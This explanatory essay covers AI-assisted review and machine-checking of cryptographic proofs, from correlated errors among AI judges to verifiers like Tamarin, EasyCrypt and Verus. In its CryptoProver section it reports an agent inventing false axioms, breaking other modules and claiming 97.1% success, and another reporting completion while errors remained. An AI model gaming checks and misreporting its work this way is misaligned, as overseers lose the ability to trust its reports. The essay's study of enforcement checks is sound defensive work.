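People often use several reviewers when one is unreliable, but this helps less when the reviewers miss the same flaws, as AI reviewers often do. If three reviewers each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only about 3%.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) gives an example in which the shared mistake was a false alarm. More than 80 AI agents searched for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten of them were assigned to confirm one suspected flaw, and all ten did, including a senior agent acting as arbiter. The suspected flaw was that OpenSSL's response would reveal whether an altered message had decrypted to correctly formatted data, which an attacker could exploit. A separate agent that had not seen the discussion then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Two of the cases would have produced different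 responses if the flaw were real, but they produced identical ones, so the flaw did not exist.

The ten approvals all rested on the same unexamined assumption, which all the agents had made, that correct formatting meant the software had recovered the real key. This is true for the original message, but an altered message with correct formatting gives a wrong key, which fails the next check just as incorrect formatting does. The project then required actual tests, and a second search of OpenSSL found a real vulnerability of moderate severity.

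*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

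Kohli then calculated how strongly each pair of judges' errors were correlated. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation φ among k judges into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6. Three further tests gave similar results. The judges assessed sentence pairs from another source in one, chose the more plausible of two explanations in another, and chose the better of two AI responses in the third, RewardBench.

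| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| AI responses (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did better than the panel in three of the four tests and about as well in the other, though nobody would know in advance which judge was best. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seems. In the main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

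These numbers should not be applied directly to proofs. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and the "correct" answer is only the one people chose most often. Models that read such sentences more literally than most people do would repeatedly be marked wrong for the same difference in interpretation. Ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because the panel provided only 2.67 effective votes even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. The models are also at least about a year old. Kohli notes that correlation may differ in tasks such as code review, where the output is more than a label.

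Proof reviewers have an advantage over panels that classify sentences, because they can explain an objection and the panels can only vote. If one reviewer out of nine shows that a lemma's condition fails, the other eight approvals don't matter. A majority vote would have discarded the one test that refuted the OpenSSL finding. A team that uses several AI reviewers should therefore examine every specific objection and never decide by majority.

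### What a different model adds

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a model from reliability engineering to explain the value of a different reviewer. It separates the flaws a reviewer misses at random from those that anything built on the same components would also miss. Suppose a language model has a blind spot that covers 10% of flaws, and each run misses 20% of the others at random. One run misses 28% of all flaws, and three runs together miss about 11%. More runs can't bring this below 10%. One run and a second reviewer that also misses 28% of flaws, but independently, would together miss about 8%.

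The advantage of using two different models instead of rerunning one depends on the size of a model's blind spot, the share of errors it misses on every run. Nobody has measured that for proof review. If the blind spot is 2%, several runs of one model could do better than one run each of two models. Rerunning a model is worthwhile up to a point because it catches errors the model missed at random.

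Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best model from each family provided 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel.

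Even reviewers with nothing in common can miss the same errors when a problem is hard. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. If a proof step is hard enough to mislead the model that wrote it, it may mislead a human reader and a rival model for the same reason.

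The practical evidence for using a second model is encouraging but limited. zkSecurity, which audits cryptographic software, has the impression that reviews work better when a different model does the checking, but cautions that nobody yet knows whether this is true, or why it would be. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a mathematics paper that Claude agents drafted, describes four full audits by OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Three of them found errors, which were then corrected and checked again. These repeated findings are a reason to keep auditing after the first round of corrections, but without a comparison to audits by another Claude agent, we can't tell whether it would have found the same errors. The human author, who checked selected arguments in detail, also found that part of one result was missing.

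Changing the method of review may matter more than changing the model. The agent that refuted the OpenSSL finding succeeded because it ran the software instead of reasoning about it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a similar experience with a formal description of AIR, a language used inside the program verifier Verus. The project's own validator reported complete success in every round, but four of the six independent reviews found faults and gave specific counterexamples. In the fourth round, a reviewer built an input that two parts of the system interpreted differently, which led the system to certify a false result. The project added a permanent test to check that every later version rejects that input.

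## Putting the argument through a mechanized verifier

Human and AI reviewers sometimes approve a proof with a missing step. A mechanized verifier should reject it, but somebody first has to translate the argument into a language the verifier can process. The verifier must also suit the question. For example, a tool that looks for flaws in the order of messages won't show whether a key is long enough, and checking code against a specification won't show whether the protocol behind the code is secure.

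### Symbolic protocol analysers

ProVerif and Tamarin analyse protocols in the Dolev-Yao model, in which messages are expressions instead of strings of bits and cryptography is perfect. The adversary controls the network and can build or take apart any message for which it has the keys. Without the key to an encrypted message, it learns nothing about the contents.

According to *CryptoFormalEval* (Curaba, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2024), Tamarin takes as input rules for how the protocol proceeds, equations for the cryptographic operations, and a property written in a logic that can express the order of events. For the Needham-Schroeder protocol, one rule would let Bob reply when he receives a name and a number encrypted with his public key. An equation would make decryption undo encryption. The property might be that whenever Bob finishes a conversation that seems to be with Alice, Alice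 has earlier started one with Bob.

Tamarin starts from a hypothetical violation of the property and works backwards through the events that must have led to it. The property holds if every possibility ends in a contradiction, while any consistent possibility is an attack. For Needham-Schroeder, the search would lead to Lowe's attack, in which Alice has started a conversation only with Mallory.

A pass covers any number of simultaneous conversations, whereas FDR, the program that Lowe used, covered only a small system. However, no algorithm can settle every question of this kind, so Tamarin's search may never end. The user can often help by adding an intermediate lemma. ProVerif simplifies the protocol, for example by ignoring how many times a step has happened, so it usually finishes but sometimes reports an attack that can't occur.

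Symbolic tools assume perfect cryptography, which hides several of the flaws described earlier. GCM's colliding counter values have no symbolic equivalent, and Ma and colleagues point out that these tools can't express how likely an attack is to succeed. The attack on RSA screening multiplies signatures, so an analyser could find it only if the user's model included multiplication.

Curaba and colleagues also had language models use Tamarin to look for flaws in new protocols. The models, now long out of date, often got Tamarin's syntax wrong. Claude models also tended to repair the flawed protocol. A reviewer should still watch for this, because verifying a repaired protocol provides no evidence about the original.

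### Tools that calculate probabilities

CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt work in the computational model, where messages are strings of bits, the adversary can run any program within its limits, and the result is a bound on its probability of success. Both tools use game-based proofs. The first game is the attack, written as a program. Each step changes the program slightly and bounds the effect on the adversary's probability of success, until that probability is obvious in the last game.

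CryptoVerif takes the first game and a list of assumptions, then searches for the proof steps automatically. Ma and colleagues note that CryptoVerif uses a fixed set of transformations, so a proof that needs a new kind of reduction, or facts about a scheme's mathematics, takes a lot of manual guidance or can't be done. EasyCrypt can express any reduction, but the user has to write the intermediate games and prove each step.

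Course slides by Stoughton (2024) show what EasyCrypt code looks like. A random function is a module with a table and two procedures. The procedure `init` empties the table, and `f` looks up its input in the table, first adding a random output if there is none. The adversary is a program whose code is unknown, and its declaration includes `{RF.f}`, so it may call only `f`. A reviewer should read such permissions closely, because an adversary that could also call `init` could change the function during the attack, and one that couldn't call `f` would make the theorem useless.

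Blanchet (2011) notes in *CryptoVerif*, his lecture slides on the tool, that the computational model ignores side channels such as timing and power consumption. A pass in either tool therefore covers only what the adversary can learn from the messages and answers the game gives it.

### Proof assistants and program verifiers

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle can check proofs about anything a user can define in their logic, including probability, number theory and programs. They have no built-in notion of an adversary, so cryptographers first need a library that provides one. CertiCrypt does this for Rocq and CryptHOL for Isabelle. Lean has a newer library, VCVio, but Ma and colleagues chose EasyCrypt partly because VCVio's core definitions still change often. A reviewer of a Lean security proof should note which version of the library it uses.

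Verus checks programs written in Rust, and SPARK checks programs written in a subset of Ada. The programmer adds contracts, which state what must be true before a procedure starts and what it guarantees when it ends. For a loop, the programmer also supplies an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass. The verifier turns the code and contracts into logical formulas and gives them to an automatic solver.

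Suppose a payment terminal has a procedure that compares two 16-byte authentication tags. The contract requires the result to be true exactly when the tags are equal, and the loop invariant is that all the bytes compared so far have matched. If the solver proves every formula, the procedure is correct for all 2^256 pairs of tags, which are too many to test. But a procedure that stops at the first mismatch also satisfies this contract, and its running time reveals how many leading bytes of a guess are right. Koblitz and Menezes mention a practical attack that measures how long a device takes to check a tag.

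Some projects connect the code to a security theorem. Koblitz and Menezes describe a reference implementation of TLS 1.2, the protocol that secured web pages at the time, with about 5,000 lines of verified code. Its security proofs leave out timing attacks and give no concrete bounds, and the code was not optimized for speed.

| Kind of tool | What it takes in | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
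|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic analysers (ProVerif, Tamarin) | Protocol rules, equations for the cryptography, a property | Can an adversary break the protocol by intercepting, combining and replaying messages? | Weak cryptography, probabilities, key lengths, errors in the code |
| Computational tools (CryptoVerif, EasyCrypt) | Games written as programs, assumptions and, for EasyCrypt, a proof | How likely is an adversary with given limits to succeed? | Whether the assumptions hold, side channels, differences between the game and the product |
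| General proof assistants (Lean, Rocq, Isabelle) | Definitions, a theorem and a proof | Does the theorem follow from the definitions and axioms? | Whether the definitions describe the right adversary and system |
| Program verifiers (Verus, SPARK) | Source code with contracts and invariants | Does the code meet its contracts for every permitted input? | Whether the contracts are sufficient, whether the protocol is secure, how long the code takes |

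A failed verification is also easier to interpret in some tools than in others. When a symbolic analyser finds an attack, it shows each step, so the user can check whether the attack would work against the real protocol. When an EasyCrypt proof gets stuck, the theorem may be false, or the proof may only be missing a lemma.

### Replacing a random permutation by a random function

A step that appears in many security proofs shows what these tools actually check. A block cipher such as AES turns each n-bit block into another n-bit block, and two different inputs never give the same output. Cryptographers therefore model it as a random permutation of the n-bit strings. Proofs are easier with a random function, which picks each output independently and may repeat one. The switching lemma bounds the cost of replacing one with the other. For an adversary that makes at most q queries and then outputs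 0 or 1, it states that

|Pr[output is 1 with a permutation] − Pr[output is 1 with a function]| ≤ q(q−1)/2^(n+1)

The proof writes both cases as programs that share as much code as possible. Each program keeps a table of earlier queries and answers. If the adversary repeats a query, it gets the same answer again. For a new query x, the programs do the following:

```
Random permutation                     Random function

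y ← random n-bit string                y ← random n-bit string
if y is already an answer:             if y is already an answer:
    bad ← true                             bad ← true
    y ← random unused string
store (x, y) and return y              store (x, y) and return y
```

The variable `bad` starts as false and has no effect on the answers. It only marks the point after which the programs can behave differently.

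1. Until `bad` becomes true, the programs do exactly the same thing. The probability that the output is 1 and `bad` is still false is therefore the same in both.
2. Any difference between the two output probabilities must come from runs in which `bad` becomes true. These runs have the same total probability in both programs, so the difference is at most Pr[bad].
3. When the table contains k answers, a new random string matches one of them with probability at most k/2^n.
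4. Over q queries, Pr[bad] is at most (0 + 1 + … + (q−1))/2^n, which equals q(q−1)/2^(n+1).

With q = 2^32 queries, the bound is about 2^-65 for a cipher with 128-bit blocks, which is negligible. For a cipher with 64-bit blocks it is about 1/2, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing after 2^32 blocks, or about 34 gigabytes of data. The bound is also close to the advantage an adversary can actually achieve by waiting for a repeated answer. With 64-bit blocks, a random function repeats an answer within 2^32 queries about 39% of the time, while a permutation never does.

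### The error in the usual proof

For years, the usual proof of this lemma took a shortcut. It argued that a random function that happens to give no repeated answers is just a random permutation, so the following probabilities must be equal:

Pr[output is 1 with a permutation] = Pr[output is 1 with a function, given no repeated answers]

Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin (2010), in *Programming Language Techniques for Cryptographic Proofs*, describe how Bellare and Rogaway found a subtle error in this reasoning and gave a counterexample to it, although the lemma itself is true.

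The problem already appears with one-bit strings. Suppose an adversary first asks for the answer to 0. If the answer is 0, it stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it asks for the answer to 1, and outputs whatever it gets. A random function leads to three possible runs:

| Answers | Probability | Output | Repeated answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then the adversary stops | 1/2 | 1 | No |
| 1, then 0 | 1/4 | 0 | No |
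| 1, then 1 | 1/4 | 1 | Yes |

A run has no repeat with probability 3/4, and given no repeat, the output is 1 with probability 2/3. With a random permutation, the second answer must differ from the first, so the output is 1 with probability 1/2. The supposed equation would therefore require 1/2 to equal 2/3.

The equation fails because the adversary sometimes stops early. A run with only one query can't contain a repeat, so discarding the runs with repeats makes these short runs too common. The lemma still holds for this adversary. It outputs 1 with probability 3/4 for the function and 1/2 for the permutation, and the difference of 1/4 is below the bound of 1/2.

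Writing the argument as games exposes the error. To condition on "no repeated answers", a program would have to discard the whole run after a repeat and restart from the first query, but the permutation program keeps the earlier answers and redraws only the last one. The two programs are different, so a proof assistant would not accept a step that treated them as the same. The correct proof avoids conditional probabilities and compares the two programs run by run.

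Bellare and Rogaway's game-based proof assumed that the adversary never repeats a query and justified the bound on Pr[bad] only informally. Barthe and colleagues filled both gaps using CertiCrypt. CertiCrypt can confirm the first step of the argument by checking in the code that the programs differ only after setting `bad` to true and that nothing sets it back to false. To bound Pr[bad], they proved a general rule about how likely such a flag is to be set over a series of queries.

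Affeldt, Tanaka and Marti had earlier written a machine-checked proof of the lemma in Rocq, but Barthe and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only adversaries that make no random choices and fix all their queries in advance. The adversary in the example decides whether to continue after seeing an answer, so the theorem excludes the behaviour that broke the usual proof. The Rocq proof is valid and passed the verifier, and only someone who read the definition of an adversary would have noticed the restriction. Lochbihler, Sefidgar and Bhatt (2025) have now also given a machine-checked proof of the lemma in Isabelle.

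### An early automated proof and its critic

Early computer-generated security proofs did not impress everyone. *Automated Security Proofs with Sequences of Games* (Blanchet and Pointcheval, 2006) presented a tool that found a proof for Full Domain Hash, one of the simplest signature schemes. The scheme uses a function f that anyone can compute but only the signer can invert. The signature on a message m is s = f⁻¹(h(m)), where h is a hash function, and anyone can check that f(s) = h(m). The RSA signatures in the screening example have this form.

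Bellare and Rogaway had already given a reduction for the scheme. The reduction treats h as a random table that it fills in. To find an input that f maps to y, it picks one of the forger's hash queries at random and answers it with y. For every other query, it picks a random r and answers f(r), so that it can later sign that message with r. If the forger forges a signature on the chosen message, that signature is the input the reduction needs. With q_h hash queries, the guess is right about once in q_h attempts, so the bound is worse by a factor of q_h.

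For RSA, Jean-Sébastien Coron later reduced the loss from q_h to about q_s, the number of signatures the forger requests. This is a large improvement in practice, because a forger can compute hashes on its own but needs the signer for every signature. With 2^60 hashes and 2^30 signatures, Coron's guarantee is about a billion times stronger.

Koblitz (2007), in *Another look at automated theorem-proving*, compared the automated proof with the human one and found it much less satisfactory. Koblitz and Menezes summarize his objections:

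- The automated proof contained no reduction. It formalized an intuitive argument and never simulated the forger's interaction with the signer.
- It arrived at the factor q_h for a different reason, namely that f might be easier to invert at some points than at others.
- It was unclear whether the tool could be changed to give Coron's better bound.
- The proof calculated probabilities in a way that is inappropriate if a significant share of the keys are weak.
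- The tool consisted of 14,800 lines of code.

Later tools resolve most of these objections. *Formally Certifying the Security of Digital Signature Schemes* (Zanella Béguelin, Grégoire and colleagues) uses CertiCrypt to check two proofs of Full Domain Hash, one following Bellare and Rogaway's original argument and one with Coron's bound. Both contain real reductions, and the factor q_h in the first comes from the guess, as in the human proof. The amount of code also matters less, because Rocq's kernel can recheck the finished proof.

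Zanella Béguelin and colleagues partly agree with Koblitz about the automatic approach. They write that it is hard to recover a reduction from CryptoVerif's output, and that such a reduction would probably not give the best bound. CertiCrypt produced better proofs because people supplied the ideas. No tool can determine how the theorem should account for weak keys, so a reviewer has to find where the game chooses the keys and check that the probability is an average over that choice.

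In 2019, Koblitz and Menezes still considered it an open question whether machine-checked proofs would take less human effort, and be more reliable, than well-written human ones. Researchers found the gap in Dilithium's proof while formalizing the proof, which is evidence that machine-checked proofs can be more reliable. But they still took a lot of effort. Ma and colleagues report that the formal proofs for ML-KEM, one of NIST's new encryption standards, took more than ten experts one or two years.

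### Agents that write the proof

ShannonProver, a system built by Ma and colleagues, automates much of this work. A human expert still writes the specification. An agent called the decomposer then plans the intermediate games and splits the theorem into lemmas. Other agents try to prove the lemmas by sending EasyCrypt one command at a time. If they fail, the decomposer receives the partial proof and can restate the lemma, split it or change the plan. In the run on ChaCha20-Poly1305, it reworked about 20% of the lemmas.

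In these experiments, the decomposer had to leave the theorem and the supplied definitions unchanged, and it could add its own definitions only in a marked part of the file. This prevents it from proving an easier theorem under the original name. EasyCrypt then checks the whole finished file from scratch, and the system rejects the proof if any admitted step remains. Mistakes by the agents can therefore waste time, but they can't make an invalid proof pass unless EasyCrypt has a bug.

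| Scheme | What the agents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MEE-CBC | Plan and prove three theorems, with an existing verified library | All three proved with 33 new lemmas, in 23 to 41 minutes per theorem |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Plan and prove everything from the specification | Complete proof in about 5 hours, for about $420 |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Prove the lemmas that human experts had planned | All proved within a day, for about $234 |
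| CMAC | Prove 333 statements from a human development | 299 proved by agents, 5 kept their existing proofs, 29 unfinished |

The 29 unfinished statements for CMAC, a message authentication code, include the final security theorem, and some of the finished proofs rely on unproved results. There is therefore no complete proof of CMAC's security here, even though 91% of the statements now have proofs. A reviewer who heard only that percentage might think the security proof was nearly done.

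Experts took a few person-weeks for MEE-CBC and the system needed about two hours, but the agents started with finished definitions. Experts who knew the project told Ma and colleagues that most of the judgment had gone into choosing the right abstractions, which human experts often discover only while writing the proof. For ChaCha20-Poly1305, nobody has a record of the original effort, so the figure of a few person-months of human work is an estimate.

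The models may also have seen some of the human proofs in training. The proofs for MEE-CBC and ChaCha20-Poly1305 are included with EasyCrypt as examples, but the proof files for CMAC have apparently never been public. Memory could therefore help least with CMAC, the unfinished case. But CMAC also differs from the other cases in other ways, including that the decomposer had no role in it, so the results don't show how much memory contributed.

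The full benchmark has more than 1,600 lemmas, from textbook schemes to the new NIST standards. Ma and colleagues tested the parts of their system on a sample of 40. A single agent proved every lemma that mainly required stepping through a procedure. Single-agent runs succeeded 67% of the time on lemmas that needed an invariant or a step between games. Starting additional agents from earlier points in the proof raised the success rate on these lemmas to 90%.

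### How the agents fail

In runs without ShannonProver's support, the agents kept making a few kinds of mistake.

One mistake was to go into detail too early. An agent correctly saw that it should apply a known result about a procedure call, but then used a command that replaces every call with the procedure's code. EasyCrypt accepted the command, and the result no longer applied because the call was gone. The attempt failed after 35 minutes.

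Another agent chose a lemma because its name resembled names in the goal, and spent more than 25 minutes trying to apply it. A third found the right plan four times but never carried it out. The plan used a lemma that needed its arguments in an exact form, and the agent switched to simpler commands that did not advance the proof. Agents also kept trying small variations of a failing step when the real mistake was much earlier in the proof.

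ShannonProver handles many of these problems with a conventional program that runs after each command, works out which lemmas fit the current goal, and fills in the arguments that the goal determines. The agents made about as many mistakes with this help as without it, and they made more on lemmas that needed an invariant, because they attempted stronger invariants. But they spent a much smaller share of their budget recovering from mistakes.

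These mistakes matter to a reviewer mainly when the agents give up. As the examples show, an agent can fail on a lemma that is true and even fairly easy to prove, so a failed run is weak evidence that a protocol is insecure.

Proofs that pass the verifier can still be awkward to maintain. Two experts compared the agents' proofs for ChaCha20-Poly1305 with the human ones and found room for improvement in the agents' proofs of the harder kinds of lemma. For five lemmas, though, the agents' proofs were better on every count. The human proof of one of these lemmas tracked how many blocks were left to encrypt and took 23 lines. The agent's proof took seven lines, using the fact that the ciphertext so far, followed by the encryption of the rest, always equals the encryption of the whole message.

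### Writing the proof in one attempt

Models do far worse when they can't try commands and see the response. In *Scratchy*, Ren, Li and Zhang (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 64 proofs to complete in EasyCrypt, with one attempt at each. The models produced 11 acceptable proofs out of 256 (4.3%) when given a rough description in words of how the parts of the proof fit together, and 54 (21.1%) when given a detailed diagram of the same relations. Shuffling the diagram's arrows cut the number to 24, so the models were using the structure and not just benefiting from having a picture.

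The same models correctly answered at least 97% of the multiple-choice questions about EasyCrypt, so recognizing valid code is evidently much easier than writing it. Many of the failed proofs contained syntax errors or attempts to rewrite an expression that wasn't there, which a model could often correct after seeing the error message. The proof scores therefore don't establish a limit on what models can prove with a verifier's help, and newer models have since appeared.

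Only 10 of the 54 successful proofs matched the official ones. Comparing a model's proof with a reference solution would have wrongly rejected the other 44.

### When the formalization doesn't go through

Some of the most useful results of formalization come from the parts of a written proof that are hard to formalize. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptographer who worked with AI agents to check a new definition of a matrix's branch number, which measures how well part of a cipher spreads small changes. Within two days, on a laptop, they produced a Lean proof and found a subtle gap in the informal argument. The system uses a separate agent to compile the result and look for steps assumed without proof, because the agent that writes the proof sometimes stops while errors remain.

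The human formalization of CMAC took three person-months, partly because the written proof had small errors and one part could not be formalized as it stood. The people who formalized it found another argument, but their bound is looser than the original paper's. An engineer who relies on the machine-checked proof has to use the looser bound when deciding how much data to authenticate with one key.

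## Auditing a proof that the verifier accepted

A verifier's success message applies only to the files, settings and assumptions that the verifier used. An agent that can edit these may get the message without proving the intended claim. Before relying on it, a reviewer should confirm six things:

1. The whole project builds from a clean copy without errors.
2. The main statement and its definitions are the ones that people approved.
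3. No step is admitted.
4. The proof uses no axioms except those the reviewer has accepted.
5. All other modules still verify after the last change.
6. An independent checker accepts the same proof.

The remaining three of Kevin Buzzard's four questions are whether the project compiles, whether the theorem it proves is the one in the statement, and whether the proof could depend on a kernel bug. Torres (2026) summarizes them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

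Even compiling the code can be difficult. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. As Xena recounts, he told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. Buzzard had made his first attempt in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

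### CryptoProver's first campaign

The messaging app Signal uses curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library written in Rust. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how Sun, Fong and colleagues built CryptoProver, a system in which a language model writes proofs about such code and the program verifier Verus checks them.

The first large test used a copy of the library that people had already verified, with every proof replaced by an admitted step. This left 1,178 open obligations (statements that still need a proof). The agent was not allowed to change the specification, add axioms or break other modules. A program enforced the first rule after every round of work, but the other two were only instructions in the prompt. After 24 runs, which took 52 hours and cost $1,452, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the library's proof conditions.

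A manual audit of the whole library found eleven proofs that rested on axioms the agent had invented, and ten of those axioms were false. Five other proofs passed on their own but broke proofs in other modules. The agent had violated both rules that existed only in the prompt, while the rule that a program enforced held in all 451 rounds.

Every invented axiom was defective because it made a claim about an output without requiring any connection between that output and the input. The most extreme one was about compressing a point on the curve into a string of bytes. In a correct lemma, a string s is the right encoding of a point P if the library's function turns P into s. The agent's axiom left out that condition, which made every string the right encoding of every point. Applying the axiom to one point and two different strings implies that the strings are equal. Any statement follows from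 that contradiction, including that a faulty function is correct.

A single false axiom can support any number of other proofs, so even sixteen bad proofs out of more than a thousand can be a serious problem. The share of finished proofs means little until someone has checked the axioms.

The output the agent used as evidence of success showed neither problem. The agent looked at results one module at a time, and Verus accepts an axiom regardless of its source. In one run, the agent got the last three obligations in a module to verify by writing false axioms in a neighbouring file and citing them. The run took half an hour and cost $14, so it looked like an efficient success.

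Every invented axiom that Sun and colleagues traced came from a long session in which the model kept rereading its own growing record. The difficulty of the proofs doesn't explain the cheating. Sun and colleagues first had the agent try to prove the eleven axioms as written, and it proved none in 34 rounds, which is unsurprising since ten were false. In a fresh session, the same model wrote corrected versions of all eleven and proved them for $45.

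### Enforcing the rules with programs

Sun and colleagues concluded that a program has to enforce each rule. CryptoProver now runs eight checks after each round, and the agent's report does not affect the result.

Two of the checks protect the claim. One requires the specification to match, byte for byte, a copy saved before the agent started. The agent can't access that copy, so it can't alter both. The other rejects any edit to files that must stay fixed, such as the library of trusted facts.

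Three checks look for missing proofs. The first counts the admitted steps and gives credit for a round only if the number has fallen. The second compares the names of the axioms with the original list. The third looks for other commands that make Verus accept a claim without proof, which the first two checks would miss. Program verifiers often have such commands, and the next section describes an agent that used one to suppress SPARK's proof obligations.

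The other three checks have separate purposes:

- One verifies every file the agent edited, and the area around the current module, to catch broken proofs elsewhere.
- One rejects changes to the verifier's settings or to the checking programs.
- One rejects attempts to read the original proof from the project's version history. This matters for measuring the agent's ability, but not for deciding whether the code is correct, because a copied proof is as valid as a new one.

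The final experiment was harder than the first campaign because the agent also had to write the internal specifications, the intermediate statements between the trusted facts and the library's public contracts. CryptoProver, running on Claude Fable 5, finished in 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. Verus then reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors on a fresh machine. The proof had no open obligations and used 48 axioms, all of which people had supplied at the start. The library's executable code had not changed. A second run with Claude Opus 4.8 also succeeded, but took 62.3 hours and cost $857.

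The original developers report that their verification took three people five months. Sun and colleagues caution against comparing this directly with the 11.4 hours, because people had already supplied the contracts, the trusted facts and the order of the proofs. They had also tuned the system on this library, so it may do worse on others.

The agent wrote some of the statements it had to prove, but the public contracts were fixed, so it could not have proved them if its internal statements had been too weak. An earlier run made the mistake of freezing the internal statements too. It stopped with 47 obligations open, at least two of which were impossible to prove because the agent had written false statements. Once the agent was free to correct its own statements, it fixed the false ones with the help of counterexamples that Verus had checked.

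The eight checks show that the agent added no assumptions, but they don't cover the assumptions that were already there. For example, the final proof uses a trusted lemma about shifting the bits of a 128-bit number, as does the human-written proof of the library. Instead of a proof, the lemma has a placeholder that assumes a contradiction. According to its comments, the placeholder is temporary until Verus's standard library can support a real proof. A comparison with the starting files can't reveal a problem like this, so someone has to read the list of trusted facts at least once.

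### Checking the whole project

Sun and colleagues also gave the final task to the same model without CryptoProver's checks and other support. After 7.4 hours and $1,117, it reported that it had finished, but the project still had five compiler errors and two verification errors. The last checks it completed covered only individual modules, and it stopped while a check of the whole library was still running. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often a model would make the same mistake.

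Verus can also accept modules separately but reject them once they are combined. It lets a lemma cite another that hasn't been proved yet, so two lemmas can each pass by citing the other. In one experiment, CryptoProver split a file of 23 lemmas among four groups of agents, which proved 11 of them separately. When the system merged the results, some of the proofs relied on each other in a circle, and Verus rejected the file.

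A low error count can be misleading too. A compiler error can stop Verus before it reaches most of the proofs, so a project with hundreds of open problems may briefly show only two errors. Verus once crashed before printing its summary, and CryptoProver now treats the error count as unknown whenever the summary is missing. Someone reading a log should do the same, and look for a final summary of the whole project instead of taking a lack of error messages as success.

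It also helps to record which version of the verifier accepted the proof. When Artificial Wasteland rechecked its 26 Lean files, two no longer compiled under the newest release. For eight theorems, Lean listed an additional axiom, even though nobody had changed the files, because the new release used a different proof of a basic fact about numbers. The axiom was one of Lean's standard three, so nothing was wrong, but a reviewer comparing the two lists would have had to find out why they differed.

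### Permitting only harmless commands

*ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to write Rocq proofs that every task in a real-time system will meet its deadline. In real-time systems, such as those that control machinery, a late response can be dangerous. Researchers usually write these proofs by hand, and Liu and colleagues cite several reports of errors in published ones.

Their system requires a separate audit to establish that the lemma is unchanged and that the proof doesn't bypass it, even when the agent says the proof is complete and the file compiles. The agent works in a sandbox where it can use approved libraries but can't modify or recompile them. The audit starts by checking that Rocq accepts the submitted file.

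Liu and colleagues also restrict the commands an agent can use, based on how Rocq classifies them. They permit commands that advance the current proof or look something up. They forbid commands that start another proof, end or abandon the current one, undo earlier steps, or change anything outside the proof. The last group includes the command that declares an axiom, but also some that seem harmless, such as one that defines new notation, which can change what the symbols in a later statement mean.

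CryptoProver's checks look for specific ways to cheat, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out one that nobody has thought of. A list of permitted commands also blocks tricks that nobody anticipated, but it suits only narrow tasks. An agent proving one lemma can establish intermediate facts inside that proof, but an agent verifying a whole library needs to write new lemmas and definitions.

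### Bugs in the verifier itself

A proof can pass all of these checks and still be wrong if the verifier has a bug. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found an exception. Kumar's proof had no admitted steps, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

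The proof exploited a bug in the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the problem. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour and then released corrected versions. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of some definitions of nested data types, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list of trees. This was a programming error, and Lean's logic was sound. The part of Lean that processes ordinary user input makes the missing check, but a malicious proof can bypass that part, so the kernel must catch such errors on its own.

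An independent checker called nanoda, written in Rust, had also accepted the proof. Nanoda made the check that the kernel lacked, but the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Its developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, but the version that accepted the proof was out of date. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had based that part of the code on the kernel's. A checker with copied code gives little protection against errors in the original, just as a second AI reviewer gives little protection against errors that both reviewers tend to miss.

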